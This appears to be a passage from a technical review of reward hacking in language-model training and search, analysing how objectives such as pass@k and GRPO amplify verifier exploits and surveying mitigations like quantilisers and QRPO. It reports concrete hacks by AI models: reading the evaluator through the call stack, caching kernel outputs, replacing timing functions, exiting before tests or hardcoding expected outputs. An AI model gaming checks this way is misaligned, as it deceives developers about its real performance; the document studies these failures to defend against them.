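Best-of-N sampling leaves the model unchanged, so if 1% of its answers exploit a scoring bug, about 8% of batches of eight will contain such an answer, however long the system is in use. Training can make the exploit common, because it raises the probability of whatever earns a reward. Whether an upper-tail objective speeds this up depends largely on whether the verifier gives graded scores or only accepts or rejects answers.

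### Verifiers that accept or reject

A hack is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. If every accepted answer earns a reward of 1, neither expected reward nor pass@k distinguishes hacks from correct answers. On a single prompt, pass@k only multiplies the ordinary gradient by k(1−p)^(k−1), where p is now the probability of acceptance, so it doesn't favour hacks. But the multiplier is largest on prompts where the verifier rarely accepts an answer. The model finds few correct answers to those prompts, so hacks can make up a larger share of the accepted ones.

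Suppose k = 8 and the model hacks 1% of the time on each of two prompts. On the easy prompt, 60% of its answers are correct, so hacks make up 1.6% of accepted answers and the multiplier is 0.011. On the hard prompt, 0.5% are correct, so hacks make up 67% of accepted answers and the multiplier is 7.2. If the two prompts are equally common, hacks make up 3% of all accepted answers. Weighting each answer by its multiplier raises that share to 63%.

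This is a calculation, not an experiment. The formulas for the best policy under a KL penalty show where such training could lead. With λ = 0.5, they give these results:

| Policy | Easy prompt, correct | Easy prompt, hacks | Hard prompt, correct | Hard prompt, hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Best for expected reward | 90.5% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 6.7% |
| Best for pass@8 | 60.5% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 14.4% |

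Averaged over the two prompts, the hack rate is 4.1% when training for expected reward and 7.7% when training for pass@8. The pass@8 policy is also more useful on the hard prompt, where the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct rises from 24% to 45%. But the verifier can't pick out the correct attempt, and two thirds of the answers it accepts on that prompt are still hacks.

These ideal policies preserve the ratio of hacks to correct answers on each prompt, but gradient training can change it. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show that when training maximises expected accept-or-reject reward, the hacked share of accepted answers grows if the sum of two terms is positive. The first term, hack bias, increases with the hacked share, because more common hacks contribute more to the gradient. The second, leakage, is positive if the changes that favour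 correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers.

In the simplest case, a softmax policy chooses between one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer. If q is the hacked share of accepted answers, hack bias is 2q and leakage is −1, so the hacked share grows only when it is above one half. Training until the verifier accepts 95% of answers lowers the hacked share from 1.6% to 0.5% on the easy prompt and raises it from 67% to 97% on the hard one. On each prompt, training on pass@8 follows the same path as training on expected reward, but at a different speed. At the start, it is about seven times as fast on the hard prompt and about one-ninetieth as fast on the easy one.

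Researchers can't detect reward hacking from rising reward. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of training, including every answer, verifier label and gradient, isn't enough to determine whether hacks exist, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. In their language-model experiment, verifier reward rose while correctness fell.

### When prompts share parameters

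A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns on one prompt affects its answers to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this effect with a small transformer and 64 multiplication questions. With only 100 possible answers, they could calculate every probability exactly. They trained on the expected accept-or-reject reward from a verifier that accepted the correct product and one wrong answer to each question. They kept this error rate fixed and varied how many questions shared the same accepted wrong answer.

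Before training, hacks made up 12.8% of accepted answers. After training, they made up 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one question and 16.0% when a single wrong answer worked on all 64. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. When each question had its own parameters, sharing the wrong answer across questions made almost no difference.

The 16.0% average is partly due to one of the ten runs, which ended at 56%. The median run ended at 11%, slightly below the starting rate. At three times the original learning rate, the hacked share for the universal wrong answer rose in every run, and by 60 percentage points overall. The more consistent finding is that the model ended up hacking more when many questions accepted the same wrong answer than when few did, at every learning rate for which training converged.

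This happens because training on each question raises the probability of a shared wrong answer if that answer is accepted there, and lowers it if the answer is rejected. For an equally likely wrong answer, the upward push is proportional to 1 − p and the downward push to p, where p is the acceptance rate on that question. Questions that the model answers well therefore suppress a hack that works only on other questions.

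Pass@k would weaken this suppression. Suppose a hack fails on the easy prompt from the earlier example but is rewarded on the hard one. Under expected reward, training discourages the hack on the easy prompt with a relative strength of 0.61 and encourages it on the hard prompt with a strength of 0.985. Under pass@8, these strengths become 0.007 and 7.1. The same reweighting would slow the learning of hacks that work mainly on easy prompts. Li and colleagues tested neither effect because they didn't train on pass@k.

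*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a related example with an exact verifier. An easy prompt and a hard prompt look similar to the model but have different correct answers, so learning the answer to one makes the model less likely to answer the other correctly. One step of pass@k training can then lower pass@1. If the successes on hard prompts were hacks, the same process could replace correct answers to easy prompts with hacks.

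Ordinary training can also overemphasise hard prompts. *Kevin* (2025), on training models to write kernels (small programs for graphics processors), reports frequent hacking with a 7-billion-parameter model. The model copied or called the reference implementation instead of writing a kernel. The paper explains that when genuine kernels fail, hacks are probably the only answers that earn a positive reward, and normalising the advantages reinforces them disproportionately. A more capable model helped, but it still found ways to leave the difficult operations unchanged.

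For accept-or-reject rewards, GRPO's normalisation multiplies a prompt's gradient by 1/√(p(1−p)). This factor is 8.2 on the hard prompt above and 2.1 on the easy one, a ratio of about 4, compared with about 650 for pass@8.

In the extreme case, no honest answer can pass the tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, where a model can still earn reward by exiting before the tests run or by hardcoding the expected outputs. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these problems with GRPO to produce a model that hacks. If a few such problems slipped into a normal training set, pass@k would give them some of its largest weights.

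### Graded scores

When answers can earn partial scores, an upper-tail objective can favour an exploit over honest answers to the same prompt. Suppose half of a model's answers are good solutions that score 0.6, 49% fail and score 0, and 1% are worthless but score 1 by triggering a bug. The table gives each answer's training weight minus the average weight.

| Answer | Expected reward | Upper-tail mean, α = 0.1 | max@8 | Entropic, β = 3 |
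|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 0.69 | 3.96 | 2.97 | 1.47 |
| Good solution | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Failure | −0.31 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.24 |

Training on expected reward makes good solutions more likely, while training on the upper-tail mean or max@8 makes them slightly less likely and puts nearly all the positive weight on the exploit. Eight attempts almost always include a good solution already, so only the exploit can raise the best score by much.

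The long-run result also depends on the strength of the KL penalty. These are the best policies at two values of λ:

| Policy | Exploit | Good solution | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 50% | 49% |
| Expected reward, λ = 0.5 | 3% | 75% | 22% |
| max@8, λ = 0.5 | 12% | 45% | 43% |
| Expected reward, λ = 0.1 | 52% | 48% | 0.1% |
| max@8, λ = 0.1 | 27% | 38% | 36% |

Training for max@8 makes the exploit almost four times as common as training for expected reward when the penalty is stronger, but about half as common when it is weaker. Once eight attempts will usually include an exploit, repeating it adds little to max@8, whereas expected reward rises by the same amount each time. But if the system also returns the highest-scoring of eight answers, an exploit rate of 27% is enough for it to return an exploit 92% of the time.

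A very large false score removes much of the difference between the objectives. If the bug awarded more than 30 in this example, the average reward would exceed 0.6, and expected-reward training would also make good solutions less likely. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robots trained on scores from visual reward models and uses the formula for the best KL-penalised policy to predict which flawed outcomes ordinary training will amplify. That policy also favours the highest-scoring errors.

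### Exploits in search and kernel optimisation

False scores above the honest range occur in practice. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, October 2026) reported exploits in CloudCast, a task to design an algorithm that reduces the cost of moving data between cloud providers. The score is 1/(1 + cost in dollars). Honest programs reached about 0.01, a cost of about $99, while hacked programs typically exceeded 0.015, a cost below about $66.

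In the published example, a program by Gemini 3.5 Flash searched the call stack for the functions that evaluate it. It tried to use those functions to test candidate solutions and pick the best, instead of solving the scheduling problem from the information provided. The researchers found such cases by reading programs, then removed every CloudCast result that scored above 0.015. This filter misses any hack that scores lower and would also remove a legitimate solution that scored higher.

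The CloudCast experiments used search instead of training. A language model repeatedly revised earlier programs, and the researchers judged each search by its highest score. In their basic design, the search keeps only the 15 highest-scoring programs, so once a hack scores 0.015, legitimate programs limited to about 0.01 can never push it out. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single hack with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parent programs and spread through the population.

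*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports two such hacks in a search for programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep. The evaluator didn't check whether programs stayed within their memory budget. In one run, the final best program was a hack, so the researchers reported an earlier one. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, one user described a program that defined a new type of list and changed what its length meant. Hacks remained common in that study even though another AI agent checked each experiment's set-up for known loopholes.

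Kernel optimisation is especially exposed to reward hacking because its score depends on measured speed. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes reported speedups of more than 1,000 times and gives the example of a kernel that returns saved outputs after its first run. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a kernel benchmark, automatic checks rejected 589 submissions by AI agents, 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit, in 6.4% of submissions, was to calculate at lower precision than the task required. Another 3.3% replaced the functions that measure running time. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of hack that appeared during reinforcement learning, including kernels that run but whose output the program ignores.

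TTT-Discover favours the highest rewards in both training and search, so a false score can spread through both. The adaptive β limits the effect of a huge score. If one of 64 attempts scores highest and the others tie, its advantage is about 28 whether its false speedup is 2 times or 1,000 times. That is still a large weight, since each of the others gets about −0.3.

### How verifier errors spread in ordinary training

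Several 2026 studies measure the effects of training a model against a flawed verifier. They all optimise expected reward or use GRPO, so they show which errors spread but not whether errors spread faster under upper-tail objectives.

Random verifier errors do little damage. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), researchers used GRPO to train a model of about a billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 18.3% with prompting alone and 44.4% after training with an exact verifier. When the verifier's labels were randomly wrong 10% of the time, two runs kept 91% and 106% of that gain. When the verifier checked only the answer's format, the model passed the check 97% of the time, but accuracy rose only a third as much as with the exact verifier.

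*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in a small model that answered questions about charts. Training on a reward for format alone multiplied the reward by 4.7 but accuracy by only 1.1. A model can learn to exploit a systematic error in the reward because the error rewards the same behaviour every time. It can't learn this from random errors, which don't consistently favour any answer.

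Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task whose true reward they could calculate exactly. A program allows or blocks requests by AI agents, and a language model has to name the features of a request that led to the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could work out which features mattered. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a mean-based policy gradient on a graded reward, using several flawed versions of the exact verifier.

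One flawed verifier checked that the named features were enough to determine the decision, but didn't penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three were enough. Its proxy reward reached 0.940 while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised true reward to 0.871. Training with the flawed verifier did some damage in all ten replication runs, though the amount varied widely.

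Another verifier checked only whether the model stated the right decision. It gave almost every answer full marks, so 137 of 150 training steps produced no learning signal. Errors that mostly preserved the ranking of explanations did no harm. Before any training, the researchers estimated how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. This estimate predicted the kind of failure when combined with whether the verifier scored too high or too low and how often it gave the maximum reward in a short trial.

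Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks without a single correct answer. A verifier model checks each response against a list of criteria, and GRPO uses the weighted share of criteria met as the reward. They compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had three models more capable than the verifiers check the newly credited criteria, and counted how many all three rejected.

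With the weak verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. Even with a strong verifier, the criteria themselves remained a problem. Judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, but judges who assessed overall quality without them preferred the original model.

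Some reward errors are harmless or even helpful. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse training a softmax policy on expected reward with exact gradients. A common but mediocre answer can gain probability and delay progress towards a better one, so scoring it too low can speed up learning. Max@k can have a similar effect without any reward error, because it often gives mediocre answers a negative weight.

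Shang and colleagues also prove that wrong rewards barely affect training if they apply only to answers that the starting model almost never gives. The guarantee covers a limited training time, and these answers must be exponentially rarer the longer that time is. It relies on each answer contributing to the gradient in proportion to its probability.

An entropic objective can cancel most of this protection. Suppose an exploit has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and earns a reward of 1, while all other answers earn 0. The exploit's probability times its weight is 0.0001 under expected reward, 0.0008 under max@8 and 0.069 under the entropic objective at β = 10. The last figure assumes exact gradients. In sampled training with batches of 64 answers, the exploit would appear in fewer than 1 in 150 batches, but it could dominate the update when it did.

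There is also evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can make hacking much more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a related model trained by reinforcement learning, on the same tool-use tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, gives their exploit rates as 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* describes this as strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with more hacking. The survey calls it suggestive, which is fairer because the comparison covers a single pair of models.

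### No direct comparison so far

No published experiment appears to compare how much the same model hacks the same flawed reward when trained on expected reward and when trained on an upper-tail objective. The closest is *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), which compares GRPO with VEPO, a method that encourages variety among the answers a verifier accepts. Like upper-tail objectives, VEPO aims to stop a model from concentrating on a few answers, but it isn't an upper-tail objective itself.

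The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method and added random errors to the verifier. When the verifier wrongly accepted 10% of incorrect answers, average accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points with GRPO and 1.8 with VEPO, while pass@32 fell by 2.4 points with GRPO and 2.0 with VEPO. In this test, encouraging variety didn't make the model noticeably more sensitive to errors. But the errors were random, and the calculations above suggest that upper-tail objectives are most dangerous when the verifier consistently rewards the same exploit.

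### When upper-tail training might hack less

Pass@k gives little weight to a prompt once the verifier accepts most answers to it, even if those answers are hacks. Consider a prompt with no correct answers and a KL penalty of λ = 0.5. If the starting model hacks 1% of the time, the best policy for expected reward hacks 7% of the time and the best policy for pass@8 hacks 20%. If the starting model hacks 30% of the time, the best policy for expected reward hacks 76% of the time and the best policy for pass@8 hacks 40%. Pass@k therefore amplifies rare hacks more than expected reward does, but is less likely to make a fairly common hack the model's usual answer.

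Unlike pass@k methods, entropic objectives keep a non-zero gradient on prompts with high accuracy, which Jiang and colleagues present as an advantage of their method. If the verifier is wrong, the same gradient continues to reinforce hacks that the verifier already accepts most of the time.

The choice of objective matters less if the checker leaves little to exploit. *CURIO* (2026) describes seven discovery tasks, most of them mathematical, in which a fixed program scores each solution and gives 0 to any that breaks the rules. One task is to arrange 26 circles in a square. Checking that the circles fit without overlapping is simple, so a record score is very likely to be a real record. A kernel's speed is harder to check, because the program under test can interfere with the measurement.

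## Ways to limit exploitation

Designers who can't build an exact checker can still limit the damage from an inexact checker's errors. Some methods restrict how much more likely the optimiser can make any one answer. Others change how scores become rewards, or lower the scores that seem least reliable.

### Quantilisers

A quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as the choices of human experts. It ranks the actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1, it imitates the trusted distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions that have nonzero probability under that distribution.

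Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. The crash is a harm that the proxy, making money, leaves out.

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser, and c(a) its hidden cost, which is never negative. The quantiliser drops every action outside the top fraction and scales up the rest by 1/q, so Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

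E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a) = E_D[c]/q.

The expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. The proof doesn't require knowing which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee when hidden effects can only be harmful. If a strategy uses an action that has zero probability under the trusted distribution, there is no limit on how bad the result could be.

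A smaller q raises the proxy reward but weakens the guarantee on hidden cost. Suppose proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the trusted distribution, whose average hidden cost is 0.02. The guaranteed net reward is then 1 − q/2 − 0.02/q, which peaks at 0.8 when q = 0.2. It is 0.48 for imitation (q = 1) and about −1 for q = 0.01.

The guarantee fails if large hidden benefits can offset hidden harms. For example, if the top tenth of actions each do hidden harm of 9 and the rest each bring a hidden benefit of 1, the trusted distribution's average hidden effect is zero, but a 0.1-quantiliser's average is −9. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that when harms and benefits are both unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. When harms are limited but benefits aren't, either imitation or full optimisation gives the best guarantee.

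Applying a quantiliser separately at each step also weakens the protection. With q = 1/2 and 20 steps, a sequence of actions can become about a million (2²⁰) times as likely as under the base distribution. Ranking whole sequences and sampling from the top half makes any sequence at most twice as likely.

A quantiliser can judge actions by their average outcomes, and its q refers to their ranking within the trusted distribution. Despite its name, it doesn't maximise a quantile. Rostek's *Quantile Maximization* does, taking the quantile over one action's possible outcomes. In the earlier example, a 0.995-quantile maximiser always chooses option C, which is worthless but benefits from a scoring bug. If C made up 1% of the trusted distribution, a 0.1-quantiliser would choose it at most 10% of the time, however high C scored.

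*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) applies the idea to agents that observe a false reward in some states. Suppose observed rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 1% of states are corrupt, with a true reward of 0. An agent that picks at random from the states with an observed reward of at least 0.9 picks a corrupt one at most 10% of the time, so its average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A maximiser might settle in a corrupt state and get 0. The guarantee can be much weaker if the agent must keep travelling between rewarding states.

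### Tests on human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded being far to the right instead of finishing quickly. In Hopper, it rewarded a walking robot for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers were neural networks that learned to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy rewards.

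In all three tasks, agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the proxy got high proxy rewards but low true rewards, and the quantilisers did better. In Hopper, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation, but those with larger q barely improved on it. In the other two tasks, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract says that quantilisation outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but the proxy maximisers were the only baseline it outperformed in all three.

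The theoretical guarantee applied only in Video Pinball. But it covers an exact quantiliser, and a network trained on a few examples only approximates one. Keeping the top 1% of Carey's demonstrations leaves about 38 of 3,835 for Hopper and 4 of 380 for Video Pinball.

### The same limit for best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling from a fixed model has a similar guarantee. The chosen answer can't do more hidden harm than all N answers combined, so its expected hidden harm is at most N times the model's average. By the same reasoning, no answer becomes more than N times as likely. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit as a 0.01-quantiliser, but its answers have a slightly lower average proxy percentile (99.0 rather than 99.5).

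A system can also draw many answers without loosening the limit on how much more likely selection can make any one answer. If it draws 1,000 answers and picks one of the top 100 at random, no answer becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in a single draw. Picking the single best of the 1,000 would raise that limit to 1,000 times.

Training on max@k removes this limit, because an answer that the starting model gives once in a million attempts can become the trained model's usual answer. A KL penalty of strength λ restores a limit if rewards are bounded. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy multiplies an answer's probability by at most exp(k/λ). At λ = 0.5, this limit is 7.4 for expected reward (k = 1) but about nine million for max@8, which is too large to be much use as a guarantee. The actual increase is often far smaller. In the earlier example, the exploit rose from 1%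 to 12%.

### Hedged selection

Khalaf and colleagues study ways to make best-of-N less dependent on the highest scores. Soft best-of-N draws N answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(s × score). At s = 0 every answer in the batch is equally likely, and as s grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws 1 + N answers, where N is a Poisson random number with mean μ, and keeps the highest-scoring one. No answer becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely as it was under the starting model. The method closely approximates the best KL-penalised policy for the proxy's percentile scores. When Khalaf and colleagues matched the two for average reward, their KL divergences from the starting model differed by at most 0.007. An operator can therefore approximate different penalty strengths by changing μ, without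 training a new model for each.

HedgeTune chooses N, s or μ using a sample of answers that have both proxy and true rewards. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, estimates how the average true reward changes as the setting increases, and finds the setting where that change is zero. The true rewards could come from a judge that is too expensive to run on every answer.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward for the answers the proxy scored highest. When this affected only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N with about 50 or more draws. They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, treated the larger model as the true reward, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where ordinary best-of-N peaked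 and then declined, the tuned methods stayed at that peak. Much of the benefit therefore comes from choosing the right amount of selection, which for ordinary best-of-N means stopping at the right N.

### Capping the influence of extreme scores

The simplest transformation, clipping, replaces every score above a chosen limit with that limit. For option C, whose bug awards 10, clipping scores at 1 lowers max@10 from 0.956 to 0.096, so C no longer has the highest max@10. However, the designer must know roughly how high a score can go without exploiting a bug, and a real breakthrough that scores above the limit gets no extra reward.

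Using percentiles as rewards avoids the need to choose a limit. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) rewards each answer with its percentile among the reference policy's answers, which is the win rate described earlier. QRPO then fits the best KL-penalised policy for this reward, using one answer at a time.

Fitting that policy normally requires a normalising constant, the average of exp(reward/λ) over everything the reference policy might say. If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, estimating the constant well at λ = 0.1 would take about 10⁴⁰ samples, because rare high rewards dominate the average. Percentile rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the constant is exactly λ(exp(1/λ) − 1). The best policy therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by

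exp(u/λ) / [λ(exp(1/λ) − 1)].

For small λ, training can make an answer at most about 1/λ times as likely, the same limit as a quantiliser with q = λ. At λ = 0.1, answers below about the 77th percentile become less likely, and the best ones become up to ten times as likely.

The table compares four methods with this limit of ten. The last two columns use the earlier example, in which 25% of a model's answers are correct and score 1, and a bug gives 1% of answers a false score of 10.

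| Method | Average percentile if scores never tie | Correct | Exploits the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 95.0 | 90% | 10% |
| Best-of-10 | 90.9 | 86% | 9.6% |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 9 | 90.1 | 83% | 9.5% |
| Best policy for QRPO, λ = 0.1 | 90.0 | 78% | 3.4% |

Training on the raw scores at λ = 0.1 would give a policy that exploits the bug almost every time. QRPO's policy exploits it least because correct answers are at the 99th percentile, so the bug's advantage over them is only 0.01. A quantiliser with q = 0.26 would be correct 96% of the time, more often than any of these methods, because the top 26% of answers includes all the correct ones and none of the ordinary wrong ones.

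QRPO also improved performance on LeetCode programming problems, raising the average share of tests passed from 20.9% to 32.7%. DPO, the best of the other methods tested, reached 30.2%. On chat tasks, QRPO led by a few points with a Llama model and roughly tied with the best alternatives with a Mistral model. The experiments did not test resistance to scoring bugs. QRPO's models were less biased towards long answers than DPO's, but so were those of REBEL, which trains on differences between raw rewards, so the reduced bias can't be attributed to QRPO's use of percentiles.

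Percentile rewards ignore the size of an improvement. In the TriMul task, a program only slightly faster than the best of the 25,600 from the untrained model would get a percentile reward of 1, and so would TTT-Discover's program, which was more than four times as fast. Percentiles are even coarser when estimated from few samples. QRPO used between one and 20 reference answers per prompt, and with one the reward can only be 0 or 1. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre suggest updating the reference policy as the model improves. This lets the reward distinguish further improvements, but it also loosens the limit on how much more likely training can make an answer. Three rounds at λ = 0.1 can make an answer about a thousand times as likely as it was originally.

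### Optimism and pessimism about the reward

Another approach is to estimate how certain each score is. Suppose five equally plausible reward models all give a familiar action a score of 0.6, but give an unfamiliar one scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. An optimistic agent, which ranks actions by their highest score, chooses the unfamiliar action, while a pessimistic agent, which ranks them by their lowest, chooses the familiar one.

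If the agent makes 100 such choices and learns the true value after the first, optimism raises its expected total. Trying the unfamiliar action once and then keeping the better of the two gives an expected total of about 73.8, compared with 60 for always choosing the familiar one. If nobody corrects the estimate, an optimistic agent keeps choosing the unfamiliar action and its expected total is only 54. Searching over many unfamiliar actions makes this worse, because the search will find those that some reward model overrates most.

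UG-TTT's bonus for disagreement between adapters is optimistic and suits problems where a program checks each solution. *From Curiosity to Caution* turns a similar exploration bonus into a penalty. It trains a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on a language model's typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the score. The network was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested on GSM8K and two other benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

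| Benchmark | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | With caution, N = 512 | Caution alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Caution reduced the losses at large N on all three benchmarks. But on the last two, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining the typicality and reward scores. Typicality is a poor guide when the aim is to discover something, because a new kind of solution is unusual even when it is correct.

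Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst case over every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour. Let m be the new policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. Let χ² be the average, over the reference policy's behaviour, of (new frequency / old frequency − 1)². The true reward then improves by at least

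r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²),

in standard deviations of the true reward. Their method maximises this lower bound.

For a quantiliser, the formula guarantees an improvement only when r is high. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, picking from the top half of the reference distribution requires r above 0.60, picking from the top tenth requires r above 0.81, and picking from the top hundredth requires r above 0.96.

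The method had better worst-case returns than ORPO in language-model training and in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and glucose monitoring. ORPO applies a similar penalty but assumes a single proxy. The method's advantage is unsurprising because its own objective defines the worst case. A more independent test sampled 1,000 reward functions at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks, and the method usually had a higher average return and less variation than ORPO. The designer still has to guess the correlation r, and Liu and colleagues chose values from 0.3 to 0.9 by searching over several candidates for each task. The correlation also gives no information about behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

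An ensemble of reward models, also tested in the language-model task, improved true reward only slightly over the reference policy, and its worst-case result was worse than that of the paper's method. An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree about it, and models trained on similar data may all learn the same preference, such as one for confident wording.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) divides an action's estimated value by one plus a multiple of its uncertainty. The uncertainty combines disagreement among five value estimators and among three simulated human annotators. In a grid world with three traps that paid a false reward, this reduced visits to the traps over the last 100 episodes from about 4,290 to 274.

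The agent's average reward also fell, from 165.87 to 1.23. Singha says this is intentional because the traps had supplied the high reward. But the real goal gave a reward of 10, so an average of 1.23 suggests that the agent seldom reached it. The formula also works only for positive values. Halving a value of −10 because it is uncertain gives −5, which makes a bad action look better.

### Raising the low quantiles

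Pessimism can also apply to the spread of a model's outputs when the reward is accurate. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets users specify improvements at any quantile of one or more rewards, then trains the model on an augmented reward that enforces them. The method is designed for rare but catastrophic outputs, such as insecure code, which an average can hide. The paper reports better quality in the targeted tails on conversation and code tasks, with overall performance maintained.

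Keeping the 0.05-quantile of a safety score above some level means fewer than about 5% of answers score below that level. A trainer can work towards this by giving a fixed bonus to every answer above the level. But the quantile doesn't measure how bad the worst 5% are, so those answers could still be disastrous.

Raising low quantiles of a faulty reward doesn't remove exploits, since exploits score high. Adding a second reward that measures something the exploit sacrifices helps more. For example, a program that cheats on a speed test might score badly on a separate measure of code security.

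### Checking the winner

A second, independent score shows how much selection has exaggerated the first. In the earlier example with normal errors, the highest-scoring of 100 answers averages a score of 3.55 but a true value of 1.77. If a second scorer has independent errors that average zero, its score for that answer also averages 1.77. If the two scorers' errors have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, the second score averages 2.66, and half of the exaggeration remains.

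A second verifier can also reject exploits. With the bug that affects 1% of answers, best-of-100 returns an exploit 63% of the time. Suppose a second verifier accepts every correct answer and accepts each exploit independently with probability 5%. If the system discards rejected answers before choosing the best, it returns an exploit about 5% of the time.

Those figures apply if each exploit has an independent chance of being rejected. Suppose instead there is a 20% chance that the second verifier has the same bug and accepts every exploit, and otherwise it rejects them all. Best-of-100 then returns an exploit about 13% of the time. Drawing more answers raises this towards 20%, and running the second verifier again doesn't help.

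There is little direct evidence on how often verifiers share errors. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell with each of three reward models. The problem therefore isn't limited to one of them, but the comparison doesn't show whether all three gave high scores to the same wrong answers.

A second check is more likely to be independent of the first if it works differently. A kernel that replaces the timing functions will also fool a second timer that calls them, but a timer on another machine, outside the program's control, would catch it. However, if the kernel is run on the same inputs for both timers, a kernel that has stored the outputs for those inputs will pass both tests.
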